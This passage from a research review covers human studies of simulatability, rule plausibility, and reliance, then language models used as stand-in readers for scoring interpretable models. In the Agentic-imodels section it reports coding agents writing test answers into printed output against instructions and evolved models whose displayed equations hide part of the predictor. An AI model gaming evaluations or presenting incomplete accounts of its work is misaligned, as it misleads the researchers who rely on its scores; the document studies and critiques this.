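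An early pilot of the third experiment suggests another way that simulating a model can interfere with checking it. Participants gave a first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. The first estimates of people with the visible two-feature model were already closer to the predictions. They had apparently learned the coefficients and used them to form their own estimates. An officer who does the same with a lending rule no longer has an independent judgment to compare with the rule's output.

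In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. All of them had the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. When shown two invented apartments, half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with visible coefficients again corrected the model less than people with hidden ones. With the message, both groups corrected it more, and visibility made no significant difference.

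People may have overlooked the strange layout, since a reminder to look at it removed the disadvantage. The evidence is weaker for the second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. There, people who could see the coefficients still tended to correct the model less, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.1).

"Overload" may also be the wrong word for the effect of showing people two coefficients and a constant. If the amount of information were the cause, showing the coefficients should have hidden the mistake more with eight features than with two. In the first two experiments, the number of features did not significantly change the effect of showing the coefficients for the invented apartment (p = 0.07 and 0.13). Perhaps even a short formula gives people something to check other than the apartment.

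Either way, the remedies are easy to try. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own prediction first, and hiding the model's internals until they want to see them. For the lender, the second suggestion would mean officers read the applicant's file before they take out the card.

### What people say about explanations and rules

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them. In the first apartment experiment, however, people reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

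Hase and Bansal checked whether people simulate a network more accurately after explanations they rate highly. In the study of film reviews and incomes described earlier, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the network "thought what it did", then predicted the network's output for an altered version of the same case.

The data showed no clear relationship between ratings and accuracy. For the reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). For the income data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal stress that these results do not rule out a relationship, and the intervals are wide. At the upper end, explanations rated 6 would go with accuracy roughly 20 points higher than explanations rated 2, which would make ratings quite useful.

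A comparison of the methods shows a similar pattern. On the income data, people gave the lowest average rating, 4.2, to explanations that compared a case with a similar known example. Yet with both datasets combined, this was the only method that significantly improved predictions about altered cases, raising accuracy by 9.5 points. People rated a combination of four methods 5.1 on the income data, but it improved their accuracy there by only 0.3 points.

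People's opinions of a rule can also conflict with parsimony. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) showed online workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible, meaning more reasonable or more likely to be true. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long one required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

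They collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules and correlated the difference in length within each pair with people's preferences. A positive correlation means that people found longer rules more plausible.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation (Kendall's τ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | 0.23 |
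| Films | −0.01 | 0.84 |

People preferred longer rules for two of the subjects and did not prefer shorter rules for any. One possible reason is that they misread "and". A rule that requires A and B applies only to cases with both, but in ordinary speech "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment on the first two subjects with extra screening questions about "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The screening also removed many more people, 31% instead of 11% for the city rules, so the second group may have been more careful in general.

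Another experiment with the film rules tested how people judge the evidence for a rule. In one pair, one rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other about 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less certain, with a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points against 1.6 for the first. When people saw such figures, the percentage influenced their preferences (τ = 0.24) but the number of films did not (τ = −0.08), so someone could apply both rules correctly and still trust the one with weaker evidence.

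Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 report by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred a display that showed the weight of every attribute for or against a diagnosis. In another study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, students found larger models more comprehensible for labour agreements, which they probably knew about, and smaller models more comprehensible for contact lenses, which they probably didn't.

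This is consistent with the finding that people work through short rules faster, because people can find a short rule easy to apply but too simple to be true, and can find a long rule convincing without working through it.

### When working out the prediction is the goal

The apartment experiments are a narrow test of simulatability, because the participants were lay people with little at stake who used one kind of model for one task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ with decision trees, rule lists, domain experts or medical decisions. They also point out that people with the two-feature model could see six facts about each apartment that the model ignored, so they may have thought it crude. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which participants may have taken for an error.

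A more basic reply is that some people need to reconstruct a prediction themselves. Suppose a court uses a risk score that gives 3 points to defendants under 25 and 1 point for each previous conviction, and labels anyone with 6 points or more as high risk. A 24-year-old defendant with two convictions is labelled "high risk" in the file. The defence lawyer adds 3 and 2, gets 5, and discovers that a clerk has entered three convictions. To find the error, the lawyer had to be able to calculate the score, but did not have to know whether it predicts reoffending or be able to make better predictions.

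Similarly, some medical scores are meant to be worked out by staff at the bedside, like a checklist, so staff can't use them at all unless they can do so by hand. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes many interpretable methods for producing models that are transparent but don't fit this way of working. Field workers who apply a decision rule without a computer are in the same position, and the apartment experiments suggest that a visible model with few features suits them best.

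In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate human schedulers, then converted the networks into decision trees. In their user study, people found the trees easier to simulate and quicker to validate than the networks (p < 0.01 for both).

Reading a model can also reveal its mistakes before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the coefficients that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they picked one apartment from the real sales and invented others that the model would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Yet showing participants the same coefficients made them worse at correcting the error. The researchers were looking for cases in which the model would fail, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. The doctors who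 found the asthma effect in the pneumonia model were also examining a whole model rather than deciding about a patient.

This suggests that a lender could have an auditor search its rule for bad predictions in advance, then give loan officers a list of the kinds of applicant for whom the rule fails. Simulatability would help the auditor find the flaws, and the officers would benefit without having to find them themselves.

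### Recent studies of reliance

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found that people can outperform a flawed interpretable model. They trained an explainable boosting machine, the additive model that did best in the benchmark described earlier, to predict hourly bicycle rentals. They deliberately gave it too little data, so its curves contained implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

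The 42 participants had jobs that involved making decisions, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They knew the model was imperfect. In a learning phase, they saw the model's curves and predictions for 16 cases, estimated the rentals, and then saw the right answers. Half of them could ask a chatbot questions, and the other half had a written list of questions and answers. All of them then predicted new cases without help or feedback.

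Their average error was 99 rentals, against 121 for the model (p < 0.001). On multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved, they got 48% right, where guessing would give 20%. Their success rate at identifying the regions where the model was badly wrong was 33%, where guessing would give 17%. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, people knew roughly 35% of the answers about the model's behaviour and 20% of the answers about where it was badly wrong. The chatbot made no significant difference to any of the results.

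People therefore improved on the model even though they could say little about where it failed. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on common sense about cycling or picked up rules of thumb from the feedback. The model also performed badly on half of the cases by design, so departing from its predictions helped more often than it would with a normal model. Since every participant saw the curves, the experiment cannot show whether the curves helped. The researchers plan a larger study with a black-box group and a group without assistance.

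Studies with clinicians have so far involved few people. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026), three attending physicians, three residents and three medical students predicted which of 205 patients would need to go back on a ventilator. When they were given a model's predictions and an explanation of which factors drove them, their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 73.2%, and the time per batch of cases fell from 206 to 53 minutes. The clinicians had a lot of room for improvement, since 43% of the patients needed to go back on a ventilator and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. They received the predictions and explanations together, and nobody could work out this model by hand. The gains may have come from accepting good predictions quickly, which does not require understanding them.

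Experience may affect how clinicians use an explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Senior clinicians checked the system's logic against the patient's data and took slightly longer with the system than without it. Junior clinicians tended to build their analysis on the system's summary and worked faster with it. The screen recordings covered nine senior clinicians and three junior ones, and the juniors' time saving was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the pattern holds, clinicians with less knowledge of their own are also less likely to check the model.

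Larger collections of evidence mostly concern explanations of black boxes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. In its reanalysis of an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably raised accuracy. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). The studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains.

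*AutoAnalysis* also found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but that the combination did not, on average, produce synergy, defined as doing better than both people alone and AI alone. For the ordinary apartments, too, people with a model did better than people without one but not better than the model itself. Participants in the bicycle study did better than a weak model, but this is not evidence of synergy because the study had no group working without a model.

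## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Testing models on people is too slow and expensive for an algorithm that has to compare hundreds of candidates. Some researchers now give the human reader's tasks to a large language model instead of relying on a count of components.

In a typical test, a program gives the language model a description of the model under study, the facts of one case and a question, such as what the studied model predicts for that case. For the lender, the description could be the rule list "if L, then default; else if D and Y, then default; else repay", and the question could be about an applicant with a high debt ratio, an old account and no late payments. The program compares the answer with the studied model's actual output, which here is "repay". The language model's simulation accuracy is the share of correct answers over many questions.

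*ConSim* (2025) used language models, which it calls "user-LLMs", in place of human readers to compare explanations of text classifiers. It cautions that they do not replace studies with real people, but says they allow much larger experiments, which can show where a human study would be worth the money.

### Simulating neurons and predicting answers

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made early large-scale use of the method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Using only this description, a language model then predicted the neuron's activations on a passage, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched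 the real activations.

Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one for every 300 neurons, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI reports that the vast majority scored poorly. EleutherAI, a research group, later estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

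A high score did not guarantee a good description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron responds to all text about some concept and to no other text. The neurons responded in only 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would. A score of 0.8 meant that the description accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the passages that activated it most strongly. A neuron could respond to "dog" in all of those passages and still not respond to most other mentions of dogs.

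Language models also write explanations of their own answers, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested whether a reader could use these explanations to predict the models' further answers. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

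The researchers defined an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that are correct. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. As a check, they made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01), although raters agreed moderately well with one another (0.39). People may therefore like an explanation without being able to predict the model from it, as Hase and Bansal's ratings also suggested.

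Later researchers extended the test to other kinds of explanation and task. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth found that reasoning a model writes before its answer is a much better basis for prediction than a list of important words, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues asked models to generate longer texts, and found that explanations helped readers more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

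### Agentic-imodels

In all of these studies, the language model judged explanations that already existed. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used its answers to design new kinds of model. They expect AI agents to do more and more data analysis, so they wanted models whose printed form suits an agent. Their program repeats four steps:

1. A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) edits a Python file that defines a class of model. The file contains the code for fitting the model to data, making predictions, and printing the fitted model as text.
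2. A program fits the model to 65 real datasets and measures its error on cases held back from training.
3. The program also fits the model to small invented datasets and gives the printed text to GPT-4o, which answers questions about the model from this text alone.
4. The agent logs both results and edits the file again, typically for 50 to 200 rounds.

For one of the invented datasets, the outcome is 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and a third feature, x₂, is irrelevant. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients, prints

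y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

A simple question is what this model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are zero. The answer is 2 × 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97, and GPT-4o passes if its answer is close enough. A harder question is which value of x₀ would give 8.95 if the other features stay at zero, because the reader has to work backwards to get the answer, 3. In an illustration of the method, GPT-4o passed three tests on a ridge regression and failed one that required working backwards, although the text contained all the information it needed.

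Some of the 200 tests cover which features matter, how a prediction changes with an input, or whether the model is compact, and others require predictions from complicated functions. The coding agent worked with 43 of the tests, and the researchers kept the other 157 to check whether its improvements would carry over to new questions. During the searches, GPT-4o answered about 33,600 questions. One person would need about 280 hours to answer that many at half a minute each.

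The researchers told the agent not to write the answers into the printed text, but it sometimes did. Several models, especially those from Codex at its highest effort setting, scored well on the 43 tests and much worse on the 157, and their printed text often contained answers to the original questions. Without these models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.65, although removing the points where the two scores differ most will raise almost any correlation.

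To compare accuracy, the researchers pooled 467 evolved models with 16 existing ones and ranked them by error on each dataset. They then divided each model's average rank by the number of models, which gives a value between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Each score below is the share of the 157 held-out tests that GPT-4o passed.

| Model | Error rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network | 0.16 | 0.17 |
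| Ordinary least squares (plain linear regression) | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM, an evolved model | 0.19 | 0.71 |

HingeEBM scored four times as high as TabPFN in the tests, with almost the same error rank. It beat ordinary least squares by only about three questions out of 157, so its main advantage over that method is accuracy. On these figures, a modeller could get nearly all the accuracy of a leading black box from a model as easy to read as a linear regression.

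### Printed text that omits part of the model

The figures are misleading because HingeEBM's printed text leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM first uses the lasso to build a sum of bent lines. If this leaves enough of the outcome unexplained, it then trains an explainable boosting machine on the remaining errors and adds that machine's corrections to the predictions. The printed text omits the boosting machine, shows straight lines in place of the bent ones, and is wrongly headed "Ridge Regression".

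Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to data in which the outcome is 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a bent line in x₂, with a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. The model printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

With the other features at zero, this equation gives 2.95 at x₂ = 2, close to the true value of 3. At x₂ = −2 it gives −3.19, while the true value is −0.6. Singh and colleagues say the hidden boosting machine captures the bend, so its prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A reader who applied the equation without error would then misstate the model's output by about 2.6.

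Eight of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues highlight have a display that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. Two of Codex's models, for example, display a short equation but predict batches of cases with gradient boosting or a blend of several methods.

Two of Claude's models suggest that hiding part of a model has little effect on its test score. SmartAdditive is a generalized additive model that prints a coefficient for each feature whose curve is nearly straight and a table of values for the rest. It has an error rank of 0.62 and a score of 0.73. HybridGAM uses the same kind of display but corrects its predictions with a hidden random forest (an average of many trees). Its error rank is much better, at 0.29, and its score is only slightly lower, at 0.68.

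The tests can miss the hidden part because they use invented data, much of it generated by simple functions. On purely linear data, the boosting machine has nothing to correct, so HingeEBM's printed equation can be accurate. On the real datasets, it probably has much more to correct. The error rank is measured on the whole program with real data, and the score on the printed text with invented data, so neither shows how well the text describes the program on real data. Some tests also take the correct answer from the function that generated the data instead of from the fitted model, so an answer can pass even if the model would have predicted something else.

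Anyone could exploit this by running TabPFN and printing the equation of a linear regression fitted to the same data. The error rank would be 0.16, and on simple invented data the equation would probably be close enough to pass many of the tests, even though TabPFN itself would be no more readable.

HingeEBM's text is therefore a post-hoc explanation with unknown descriptive accuracy, and the model is not a glass box. If the lender used such a model, a loan officer could add up the points on the card correctly, get "repay", and see "default" on the screen. Researchers could assess how serious the problem is by measuring how often the printed equation and the full model agree on the real datasets, or by ranking the equation's own predictions.

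The evolved models helped AI agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave four agents 13 datasets with a research question for each, and GPT-4o graded their analyses against those of human experts. Access to the evolved models raised the average grade by 8% to 73%, and the weakest agent gained the most. A summary that omits part of a model can still help with such work, for instance by showing the direction of each feature's effect.

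The scores also depend on which language model answers the questions. When GPT-5.4 answered the 43 development questions for 41 of the models, its scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's, but they were much lower than GPT-4o's for models with complicated printouts. The score for gradient boosting fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and TabPFN's fell to about zero. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right.

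### Readers who solve the task themselves

A language model can also do well without using the explanation if it can already do the task. Poché and colleagues found evidence of this when they repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments. They studied neural networks that classify texts, for instance by naming a person's profession from a short biography. They gave a language model 20 texts and the network's predictions, with or without explanations, and asked it to predict the network's output for 20 new texts. They used four language models, six datasets and three types of explanation: concepts (words that summarise a pattern inside the network), the importance of single words, and written reasons.

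They also tested the language model with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Without any examples, predictions or explanations, it still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

The researchers chose the texts so that the network had classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly. If the 20 new texts are split evenly in this way, a reader who always gives the true label agrees with the network on only the 10 it got right, and so scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 means 14 matches, so the reader must match at least 4 of the network's 10 errors.

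The language model had not been given any of this network's predictions, so it must have matched those errors from the texts alone. Some biographies are probably misleading, and both models misclassify the same surgeon as a physician. Someone who saw only the score of 0.7 might have attributed it to an explanation.

The clearest case was a dataset of film reviews, which are easy to classify. With no examples to learn from, all four language models gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Across all versions of the test, they agreed with the network on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, as we would expect if they were classifying the reviews without regard to the network.

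Adding explanations changed few answers. Any two versions of the test produced the same answer for 77% to 90% of the texts. Concept explanations, the most helpful type, typically raised the scores of three of the four language models by one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. Telling the language models to reproduce the network's output even if their own answers differed generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly solved the task directly, though they note that their results do not prove the explanations went unused.

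*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that a reader would have to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that gave the real name of each class as its concept. It contains no information about how the network works, but a reader who learns that "Class 0" means "surgeon" can go back to classifying the biographies. With the class names hidden, its average score was 2 points above that of the best real method, which used a sparse autoencoder, and 14 points above the score without explanations. With the class names visible, it made no significant difference.

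They make five recommendations for such tests:

- Include more cases that the network gets wrong. If 16 of 20 cases are errors, always giving the true label scores only 0.2.
- Include an explanation that merely leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several language models, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
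- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it learned in training.

The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make more use of explanations. The tests in Agentic-imodels are less open to this problem, because nobody can know in advance how an invented outcome depends on x₀. But those tests had a different form of leakage, because some models printed the answers.

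### Direct comparisons with people

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, three people, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each judged what the same explanations implied about new questions. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
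| Which of two replies people prefer | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3 did much worse. On the second task, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, which can happen if GPT-4 makes fewer random mistakes. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 as the reader for that task and kept human readers for the first. But agreement between people on the second task was low, so matching it is a modest achievement.

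Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a user study of two types of explanation, replacing the participants with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model, its memory, and how much its answers varied. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared people with algorithms that were simpler than language models and trained to use explanations. The algorithms did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that did not, although only 20 people tested each type.

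A language model's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence if the model may have read their work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that researchers had already analysed. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test on 150 passages, it attended most strongly to that word only 42% of the time.

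None of these comparisons involved people and language models reading the same formulas, trees or rule lists. Singh and colleagues did not test their printed models on people, and say it is unclear how well their score measures what people can interpret. The participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* were 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models in their work. They may read explanations quite differently from a loan officer.

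### What a pass rate leaves out

Even if people and language models gave the same answers, a pass rate would measure only how often readers succeed, not how much effort they need. In the experiments with aliens, complicated rules took people longer but had no significant effect on their accuracy, so a test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed nearly all of the difference between the rule sets.

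The tasks that are difficult for language models also differ from those that are difficult for people. On held-out questions about linear data, GPT-4o passed 29% of tests with two to four features and 90% of tests with seven to nine. A person would almost certainly find the shorter sum easier. Each figure comes from only three tests, pooled over many models, so the difference may be due to the particular numbers or tolerances used. Even so, a result like this is a reason not to treat the pass rate as a measure of difficulty for people.

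Language models also differ from people in memory. A language model can take in a printout of many pages at once, while a person has to search it and remember what they found. But a person can do long multiplication on paper, while a language model that answers immediately can't write down intermediate steps. A long table may therefore be easier than a short formula for a language model and harder for a person, or the reverse. A language model will also attempt every calculation it gets, whereas many participants in the apartment experiments probably estimated the prediction even though they had the full formula.

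Some of a language model's failures would also occur in people, because no reader can work out an answer from printed text that lacks the necessary information. A language model that gives no answer when it would have to guess, as GPT-5.4 often did, can reveal such gaps before anyone recruits participants. The lender could use one to screen hundreds of candidate models, discard those with incomplete printouts, and time a few loan officers on the rest. A high pass rate is less informative, because a language model may succeed where an officer would give up.

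Researchers could also measure effort by how much a language model writes while it reasons towards an answer. This amount might increase with the number of steps a question requires, as people's response times do. It would only be a proxy, and researchers would have to compare it with the response times of real readers before relying on it.
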